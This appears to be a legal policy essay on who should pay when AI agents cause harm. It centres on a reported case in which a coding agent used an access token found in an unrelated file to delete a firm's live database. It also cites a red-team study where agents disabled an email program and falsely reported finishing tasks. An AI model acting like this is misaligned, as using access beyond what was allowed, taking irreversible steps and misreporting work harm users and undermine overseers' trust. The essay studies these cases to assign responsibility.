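In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). It was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with a credential. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent found an access token for the company's cloud host, Railway, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live data.

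PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the model more than the model itself. He complained that Railway let one command erase a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume, and issued tokens with broad permissions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechYes (2026) reports that PocketOS eventually got the data back, but warns that part of the story comes from the agent's own account.

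Nobody at PocketOS approved the deletion. To see what difference a supervisor would make, suppose the same deletion happens at a similar company after one of its engineers approves a plan to "fix the credential problem and remove unused storage". One customer, a car rental firm, cannot see its bookings over a holiday weekend. It loses $80,000 in rentals and spends $20,000 rebuilding its records.

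| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How its models tend to fail, but not how this company stored its data | Train the model to stop and ask before irreversible steps |
| Maker of the agent product | Which tools the agent could use and when it asked for approval | Require separate approval for deletions and show what would be lost |
| Cloud host | That one command erased a volume and its backups | Ask for confirmation, limit the tokens, store backups elsewhere |
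| Deploying business | Where its data was, but not how much the token allowed | Keep the token away from the agent and hold its own backup |
| Approving engineer | The wording of the plan | Ask which storage the agent meant |
| Customer | Nothing about the agent | Keep a copy of its bookings |

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find the same pattern in AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, and users may be unaware of those weaknesses. For regulation rather than damages, Reed and colleagues would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible but hold the other companies to account according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. A court dividing fault might want to do much the same, but it first has to find a legal basis for making each party pay.

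### The engineer and her employer

In a negligence claim, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful engineer would have approved the plan. The plan did not identify the unused storage, and an engineer, unlike the restaurant owner in the earlier example, can be expected to ask which storage that was. She could reply that the agent was working on a test system and that nothing on her screen suggested it could reach live data. She might add that people who approve requests all day stop reading them closely. That argument is stronger against the employer who designed the job than as a defence for her, because the legal standard is what a careful person would do, even if most people do less.

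She probably won't have to pay in any case, because her employer is vicariously liable for her carelessness at work and has more money. Her approval may help the rental firm's claim, because it is a careless human act for which her employer is liable. If nobody had approved anything, the firm would have to show that her employer was careless to let the agent work unsupervised.

The company left a token that could destroy its live data where the agent could find it, and it had no separate backup. A court should be able to call this careless fairly easily, without any theory about AI. The engineer's click also matters less, because a careful company would not let one mistaken approval erase everything.

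The engineer may lose her job whatever a court decides. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call the human reviewer a moral crumple zone "unless the record shows what she could see". A log of the exact text she approved would therefore be useful evidence for her. But her employer usually controls that log, much as carmakers control the data from their cars.

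### The companies that built the agent

Legal scholars disagree about how well negligence law can deal with the developers of AI agents. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents weaken the link between a human decision and what the software does, and make harm harder for developers to foresee. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the basic legal tools already exist, because manufacturers answer for defects, users answer for careless use, and courts and juries decide what was reasonable.

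Foreseeability doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle in this example. A defendant generally has to foresee the kind of harm that occurs, not every step that leads to it, and a developer of coding agents can foresee that one might delete the wrong files. Researchers were already documenting such failures in February 2026. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email accounts and wide access to their own machines. Two of them ran on the same Claude model as the PocketOS agent.

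The study describes eleven cases, some involving destructive commands. One agent disabled its entire email program to try to protect a secret. Several reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases do not show how common such behavior is, but a plaintiff could use them to argue that it was foreseeable. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

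The rental firm would also have to identify a precaution that each company should have taken. An obvious one for the maker of the agent product is a separate approval step for deletions, since its software already has approval prompts for other actions. It would be harder to identify one for the model developer, which sells a general model to thousands of businesses and cannot see which of them have left powerful tokens unsecured. The firm would need evidence that better training was available and would probably have stopped this deletion, and the developer would point to the four other parties who could have prevented it more easily.

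An agent may also cause harm when everyone has been careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

Product liability could help, since it does not formally depend on carelessness. But it applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product or a service. The question rarely arises with cars, because their software is part of an object that is plainly a product. A business, however, may reach an AI agent only through the internet. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Other courts may follow that reasoning, but it would not be enough for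 the rental firm, because nobody was hurt.

### When the loss is only money

American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims, a limit known as the economic loss rule. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied it to businesses that had lost income when residents moved away from a huge gas leak nearby. The court refused to let them sue the gas company for that income, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could recover. If the shop next to the leak could recover, so might its suppliers, and their suppliers too.

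The same worry applies to a deleted database. If the rental firm can sue the model developer for lost rentals, a hotel that lost guests because they had no car might sue as well. In 1979, the same court made an exception for a restaurant that lost business because of a building contractor's delays. The landlord had hired the contractor, but the court let the restaurant sue because the work was so clearly meant to benefit it. A developer with thousands of business customers doesn't have such a close connection to one rental firm.

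The firm could argue that the deletion damaged its property, which would take the case outside the rule. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as physical damage. The argument is also weaker if the data was stored on someone else's servers and the firm later recovered it.

The rental firm does have a contract with the company that supplied its booking software, and contract law allows claims for lost income. But suppliers usually cap the damages they will pay. If the firm pays $500 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000 of its $100,000 loss. If the software company pays $40 a month for the coding agent under a similar cap, it can recover at most $480 from the agent's supplier.

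If every company pays up to its cap, the rental firm bears $94,000, the software company $5,520 and the maker of the agent $480. These shares do not depend on fault. Most of the loss falls on the rental firm, which knew nothing about the agent, rather than on the companies best able to make the agent safer.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that someone who accepts a provider's terms takes on responsibility for using the tool safely, except for serious bugs. Burgess is a theorist of how autonomous systems cooperate, and the argument is not a statement of the law. Courts commonly refuse to enforce a liability cap for fraud or deliberate harm, and many also refuse for gross negligence. Caps do have a legitimate purpose, because a company that charges $40 a month cannot insure every customer's business.

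Terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them. A traveller who had booked a van with the rental firm has no contract with the software company or the developers, so the liability caps in their terms do not limit what she can claim. But if her only loss is the extra $300 she pays for a van elsewhere, the economic loss rule will probably stop her from suing them, and she will have to claim from the rental firm. If the lost records included a note that the van's brakes needed repair, and she is injured in a crash as a result, she could sue any company whose carelessness helped cause the injury.

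### Whose agent is it?

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, so an AI agent does not qualify. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This rules out ordinary vicarious liability for the AI's own conduct, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that this creates responsibility gaps, since the AI's independence also hides the human choices behind its actions.

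Courts could close some of the gap by treating the business as if the AI were its employee. Darapaneni and colleagues think that a business which can configure, restrict and shut down an agent probably has enough control to be treated this way, although the comparison is weaker when the agent chooses its own steps. Purchases are simpler under contract law. American legislation modelled on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form contracts, so a business whose agent orders 500 tyres may well have to pay for them. There is no equally clear rule for an agent that deletes something.

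Darapaneni and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no court had yet ruled on an AI agent's actions as such. The closest rulings concern software that gave wrong information or screened people.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for false information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the policy on another page of the same website.

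Moffatt's loss was purely financial, but he could recover it because courts make an exception for careless statements that a customer reasonably relies on. The rental firm did not rely on anything the coding agent told it. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, so *Moffatt* is mainly useful as an example of how a judge is likely to react when a company blames its software.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, holding Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". That defence would in effect have made every reader responsible for supervising the AI's output.

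*Mobley v. Workday* is a more important case because the software allegedly made decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, was rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. One rejection came within an hour of his applying at 12:55 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

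In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. Federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants. In her reasoning, the legal agent is the company Workday, not its software. She saw no reason to treat a vendor differently because it used AI for this work instead of people reading résumés.

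Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its tool, without the employers' knowledge, to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination they did not know about. If the vendor could not be liable as their agent either, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

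A legal agent must be subject to its principal's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's software or watch it decide. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that employers can still end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule a rejection. Under agency law, a right of control counts even if nobody uses it. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it makes "control" mean very little in practice, because Workday could be the agent of an employer that doesn't know how the software chooses between candidates.

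In May 2025 Lin allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide group action on the age claims, covering a period in which Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed. It held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law even if the employer is not, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

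*Mobley* also bears on the human supervisor's liability. Workday relied on an older appeals court decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of these federal statutes. Lin replied that the appeals court had been protecting individuals with limited resources, and that Workday was not one. A recruiter who approves every rejection the software suggests would therefore owe no damages under those statutes, while her employer and perhaps the vendor would. The criminal cases over cars divided responsibility in almost the opposite way. But that result in *Mobley* depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination law, and no similar statute covers a deleted database.

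### Laws written with AI in mind

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected the same argument. Brinsa reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has likewise refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

AB 316 does not create a new claim, so the rental firm would still have to overcome the economic loss rule. Defendants could also still dispute causation and blame other people. The maker of the coding agent could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could blame the supervising engineer for approving the plan.

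Colorado has gone further in dividing liability, though only for discrimination. From 1 January 2027, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters. If a victim sues under the state's discrimination laws, the court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 14 May 2026, replacing the state's broader AI act of 2024, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

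If a rejected applicant wins $50,000 and the court assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, the developer owes $20,000. A contract requiring the employer to reimburse the developer would be void, which prevents the kind of shifting that left the rental firm with most of its loss. But the law does not create joint and several liability where none existed, so the applicant may not recover the full amount if one company cannot pay.

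The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. That is much more favorable to developers than the rules on foreseeable misuse in *Benavides*. A developer could state that its tool is not for hiring, expect some employers to use it for hiring anyway, and avoid liability under this law when they do.

Colorado's rule mentions only developers and deployers, so individual reviewers do not share the fault, but the law does set a standard for their work. People who suffer an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, access to the main evidence and enough information to understand the output, and must not simply default to it. A nominal supervisor does not meet most of these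 conditions. Only the attorney general can enforce this right. His office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to a business lobby's submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The lobby complains that this promise is not binding.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Makers are strictly liable for defects, including those that arise from what a system learns after its release. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that courts presume a defect if a company withholds technical evidence it was ordered to disclose.

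The rental firm would still get nothing from the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data that they did not use for professional purposes. This puts a family whose photographs an agent deletes in a much better position than a business that loses its bookings.

The directive also sensibly distinguishes outside supervisors from victims who supervise the agent themselves. Suppose an employee of a repair shop approved the plan that erased the family's photographs. If the agent was defective, its maker owes the family the full amount and cannot use its terms of service to avoid paying. The maker can then try to recover part of the money from the shop. If a family member approved the plan instead, a court may reduce the award for that person's fault.

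A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing it. Each country's law therefore governs claims that the product directive does not cover, including most claims by businesses.

### The duty to provide a real supervisor

The EU's AI Act regulates supervision more directly than any of these liability laws. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

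These duties would fit Workday's software well, since the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. They would not normally apply to the coding agent. The Act does not define "agent", and Darapaneni and colleagues note that an agent system counts as high-risk only if its use is on the list.

The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, as Goodwin notes.

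Both articles place their duties on companies, so a reviewer who misses an error does not break the Act herself. Reed and colleagues similarly hold that if staff start to approve an AI's suggestions automatically, the organisation is responsible for countering that through training and better procedures. Training alone may do little to prevent this after dozens of approvals. An employer that gave a recruiter 20 seconds per applicant would find it hard to argue that she had the support Article 26 requires, however much training she had.

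The EU AI Act provides for fines but does not give a rejected applicant a right to damages. The applicant would have to sue under national law, where a judge might treat the employer's breach of Article 26 as evidence of carelessness. The same evidence would help the recruiter if the employer tried to blame her.

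## Liability regimes proposed for AI agents

Under existing American law, a business that loses its bookings because of somebody else's AI agent will probably bear most of the cost itself. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to change that, and they disagree mainly about whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay.

The crashes and the economics of accidents suggest five tests for any such rule. It should put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, compensate victims, and be workable for courts with the evidence they are likely to have. It should not reward a company for adding a human who can't really intervene, or block uses of agents that reduce harm. These tests sometimes conflict. For example, making a developer pay every victim raises the price of all its agents, including those that make fewer mistakes than the people they replace.

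### The person who gave the instruction

An Australian asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

There is some case for holding a user liable when his request for a fitness class leads an agent to commit a break-in, since he chose to use the agent and benefited from what it did. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes that criminal law hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, with separate offences for people who knowingly get around an agent's safeguards. Few people would expect a break-in to result from such a request, so this user might not be liable under either rule.

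Pearson (2026) proposes protecting end users from all negligence claims because AI models are too complex and unpredictable. That seems right for the man who wanted a fitness class. The protection would be too generous if it also covered businesses, because a company that gives an agent access to customers' data decides what the agent can reach.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of letting agents act for people online, suggests a compromise in which account holders would be liable for fraudulent instructions, deliberate misuse and knowingly overriding required warnings, while the agent's provider would be liable for actions outside the agent's authority. The rule about warnings could backfire, because a provider that attaches a warning to every action would soon have many users who had overridden one.

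Holding the approving user liable fails most of the tests. An employee or a restaurant owner usually cannot pay a $100,000 claim, and the developer could shift the loss to them by adding an approval button. It makes more sense to hold users liable for what they actually control, such as the task they ask for.

### The business that uses the agent

A business could be liable for its AI agent's mistakes as it is for an employee's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this might remove one reason to replace staff with software. Suppose a clerk's mistakes cost her employer $5,000 a year in claims, and an agent would make the same mistakes. If the employer isn't liable for the agent's mistakes, it saves $5,000 a year by replacing her, although its customers are no better off.

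Employer-style liability is simple for victims, who do not have to find out which company trained the model. The business using the agent is liable whether or not a person approved the action, because it answers for both the person and the agent. This also gives the business a reason to restrict the agent's permissions and keep separate backups, which are often the cheapest precautions.

The rule does less to address weaknesses in the model itself. Reed and colleagues point out that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers can pressure developers by buying safer models, but only if they can tell which models are safer.

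Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, so the warning also supports their design. But they are right that an insurer needs some record of what an agent may do before it can set a sensible price.

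### Judging what the agent did

Employer-style liability still needs a way to judge what software does, because software cannot commit a legal wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed one in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so a company might escape them by having software act for it. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the software's conduct was reasonable, or treat the software as if it intended the foreseeable results. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI would remain responsible.

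In the case of the deleted database, a court would ask whether a careful engineer would have erased a storage volume without checking what was on it. The court might be able to decide this from the agent's log, without the developer's internal documents. The standard alone does not determine how the developer and the deployer should divide the damages.

Agents also make different mistakes from people, which can distort the comparison. Suppose a firm's bookkeepers make 20 costly errors a year, three of which are careless by human standards. An agent makes five, all of a kind that no careful person would make. The firm would pay for three errors with the bookkeepers and five with the agent, so it might keep the bookkeepers even though the agent would cut errors by three-quarters. A court could avoid this by considering the agent's overall record as well as the single mistake, but that would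 require reliable data on both.

### Careless developers

*Operational Agency* defends a negligence rule that divides fault among the humans involved. A developer would not be at fault for behaviour that it could not reasonably have predicted and that was not made possible by a flaw in its safety design. This protects developers who did their best, but the victims of such behaviour might get no compensation.

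The exception may be narrower than it sounds, because developers can already foresee that agents will sometimes exceed their instructions and do something irreversible. Blycha and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the businesses that deploy these agents.

Proving carelessness is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be difficult to trace to particular design choices, especially since companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. A government can afford to look for that information. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety. A rental firm with a $100,000 claim, by contrast, could easily spend more than that on experts.

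### Strict liability and disasters nobody can pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed strict liability for harm from advanced AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he compares developing advanced AI to other abnormally dangerous activities. Victims would not need to prove negligence in the developer's internal decisions, and the developer could not avoid liability by citing a human's approval as evidence of care.

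Weil also proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Suppose a developer's training methods create a 10% chance each year of a $50 million incident, which the developer could pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected harm. But if the developer has only $20 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the disaster adds just $200,000 a year to the amount it can expect to pay.

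Weil proposes recovering the missing $9.8 million a year through the smaller incidents. Since one happens every ten years on average, each would carry $98 million in punitive damages on top of the $50 million in compensation. The developer would then have a reason to reduce the larger risk before a disaster happened.

Weil's calculation of punitive damages depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If a jury put it at 1 in 10,000, the punitive award would be $980 million, almost 20 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy due process. The risks of small incidents and of disaster also have to share a cause. Otherwise the developer could avoid the penalty by preventing small incidents without reducing the chance of disaster. Weil would not require malice or recklessness, so states like Florida would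 have to change their law on punitive damages.

Strict liability for the developer alone would also give deployers less reason to secure their systems. It might discourage people from switching to safer agents, as it can discourage them from switching to safer cars.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, avoids some of this by limiting strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. The bill treats such harm as too large for victims or deployers to absorb or insure. The institute, an advocacy group, also objects to contracts that push liability onto small companies with little ability to test or fix the model. The bill would not help the rental firm, whose loss is far from catastrophic. The institute's separate product liability bill would be more relevant because, according to the institute,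 it would settle that AI models count as products.

### Everyone in the chain

Four companies could have prevented the deletion of the rental firm's data. Under joint and several liability, the firm could recover its full damages as long as one of them was able to pay. Each company would also have a reason to check the others. For example, a model developer might refuse to serve a business that leaves powerful access tokens unsecured.

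Joint liability could make a company with little fault pay for a partner it barely knew. If the other three were bankrupt, a model developer that was 5% at fault would owe the full $100,000. The developer might therefore refuse small customers, including those for whom an agent would be safer than an overworked employee. A legislature could limit joint liability to companies that control an important part of the system, such as its permissions or approval screen.

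Darapaneni and colleagues note that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among everyone in the chain from the model's provider to the human reviewer. Shapira and colleagues describe unjust enrichment, a remedy under which a court takes away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense. It could help when thousands of people each lose too little to sue, but not when the developer made no profit from the harm.

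### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own.

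The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* is the most detailed federal proposal on liability. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if they had taken "all possible care" or someone had misused the product in a foreseeable way. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of the design, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed them.

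The bill would help the rental firm considerably. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, which would remove the main obstacle to the firm's claim. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, so the agent's maker might not be able to rely on its $480 cap. The firm would still have to show a defect or carelessness. A claim of careless design generally requires a reasonable alternative, but the bill's wording is unclear on whether a strict liability claim does too.

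The bill places much less liability on the deployer. A deployer is liable in the developer's place only if it substantially modifies the product, intentionally misuses it, or the developer is insolvent or out of reach. None of these conditions applies to the software company that left a dangerous token where an agent could find it. The federal bill would therefore not hold that company liable, even though it had one of the cheapest ways to prevent the loss. State negligence law might still apply.

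If both companies are at fault, the bill makes each of them jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint liability normally covers the whole harm, while several liability covers only a party's own portion. A court would have to decide which Congress meant. The bill has no special defence for actions that a human approved, although a developer could still argue that the approval caused the harm.

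Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Longterm Wiki's *S.2937*. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill as introduced in August 2026, and no report of further progress had appeared by early December. If the bill passes, it will apply to any later suit, even one over earlier harm, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

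| Proposal | Who would be liable | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers, for carelessness or defects | Introduced September 2025; in committee |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users, for hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Trump America AI Act | Developers and deployers, for foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
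| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Developers, who must design against catastrophic risks | Under negotiation, September 2026 |

Hawley and Chris Murphy are also behind the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create civil and criminal liability for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Stanciuc, however, describes the developer's duty as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. At a Senate hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm had urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

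Representative Lori Trahan's draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service), comes closest to Ohm's advice. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people like the customer who lost a place in the fitness class, who had no contract with anyone involved.

The two remaining proposals rely on a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says that the Trump America AI Act would override some state laws but let states offer greater protection. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that the Senate negotiators' proposal would also let the government block certain models before release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let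 Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators' proposal would override state AI laws too. If those laws included ones like California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, some victims could have less protection than they do now.

### When a person clicked yes

Whichever company is liable, a liability regime must also specify how human approval affects the claim. Approval could always clear the company, never clear it, or clear it only if the company proves that the supervision was effective.

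Suppose a company's agent makes 75,000 changes a year to customers' accounts, or 300 each working day. Without any checks, 100 of the changes would be harmful, and each would cost a customer $15,000. The company can choose between three systems:

- An employee approves all 300 changes a day, at a cost of $60,000 a year. Like the testers late in Anthropic's coding sessions, she stops 5% of the harmful ones.
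- An automated check costs $40,000 a year and stops 89%, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment.
- The company adds a part-time reviewer to the automated check for another $30,000. She reads a plain summary of the two or three irreversible changes that come up each day, and stops six of the 11 harmful ones that the check missed.

The table shows the annual harm to customers and what the company would pay for each system, including compensation.

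| System | Harm to customers | Approval always a defence | Never a defence | Defence only if effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee approves everything | $1,425,000 | $60,000 | $1,485,000 | $1,485,000 |
| Automated check | $165,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 | $205,000 |
| Check and reviewer | $75,000 | $70,000 | $145,000 | $70,000 |

With a full defence, the company chooses the first system, which does 19 times as much harm as the third. It could save more by giving the employee 600 changes a day to review, because the defence doesn't depend on how many mistakes she catches. A developer whose customer employs the reviewer would benefit even more, since adding an approval button costs the developer almost nothing.

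Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says proposed "safe harbours" from AI liability might not produce meaningful governance in return.

Without any defence, the company chooses the third system, which also has the lowest total cost. The conditional defence leads to the same choice, but the customers harmed by the last five mistakes lose $75,000 and can sue only the reviewer.

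A conditional defence can also reward a company for hiring a reviewer who costs more than the harm she prevents. Suppose the reviewer in the third system cost $120,000 instead of $30,000 but still prevented only $90,000 of harm. With no defence, the company would use the automated check alone, which would cost it $205,000. With the conditional defence, it would hire her, because the third system would cost it only $160,000.

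The conditional defence makes more sense when the reviewer works for a company other than the developer. A developer can show a customer's staff a clear plan but cannot make them read it. If a qualified employee with enough time approves a plainly harmful action, her employer should pay a larger share of the damages than the developer. A legislature could let effective supervision change how the two companies divide the damages, while still letting the victim collect from either.

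The company would also need a way to prove that its supervision worked. It could plant harmful requests in the queue, as Anthropic's research vendor did, and stop them before they took effect. If a reviewer caught 45 of 50, her true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. An auditor or insurer should choose the planted requests, because the company might pick only obvious ones. The company should also show that the reviewer could reject a request or slow the queue without getting into trouble.

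### Records and missing evidence

None of these rules works well without a record of the commands the agent ran, the permissions it had, the model version it used, what any reviewer saw, and how long the reviewer had to read it.

Two recent federal efforts focus on serious incidents and would not necessarily help a small business prove an ordinary claim. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model itself, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force, told companies in October to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences for failing to comply.

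Suppose the rental firm has a 60% chance of winning its $100,000 claim with the agent's full log, and a 20% chance without it. Losing the log then saves the defendant $40,000 on average. A presumption would remove that advantage, because the court would assume a defect or ineffective supervision unless the defendant proved otherwise. The European Union's new product liability rules create a similar presumption when a company withholds evidence.

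A presumption should apply only to the company that controlled the missing record. Otherwise, a small deployer might lose a lawsuit because its supplier deleted a log. *Delegation Rights* would make the agent's provider responsible for keeping the required logs, which is sensible because the provider can build logging into the product once. Detailed logs contain customers' private data, so a legislature would have to limit how long companies keep them and who can see them.

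### Do insurers make things safer?

Compulsory insurance would help victims when the liable company cannot pay. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy it, or post a bond, before certification. Insurance also spreads the cost among customers, which was an early argument for strict product liability.

Some insurers have tried to avoid the risk. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A business may therefore think its ordinary policy covers an agent's mistakes when it doesn't. A law requiring insurance would have to specify that the policy covers such mistakes.

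In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched an insurance policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This kind of insurance requires someone to measure how well the tool performs at the start, which is useful even apart from the insurance.

Evidence on whether insurance improves safety is mixed. In a 2004 study of American car insurance laws, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, probably because insured drivers had less to lose. But Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman found in 2021 that drivers who let an insurer monitor them became about 30% safer during the monitoring. Insurance seems to improve safety when the insurer can see what customers do and charge them accordingly.

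In the example of the company with three systems, an insurer that could tell the systems apart would charge about $1.26 million a year more to cover the first than the second. An insurer that couldn't tell them apart would charge the same for both, and the company would have little reason to build the better system. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), doubt that insurers generally do much to make their customers safer. Insurers of agents have few past claims to learn from, and an update can change the product overnight.

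### Open models, many agents and deliberate misuse

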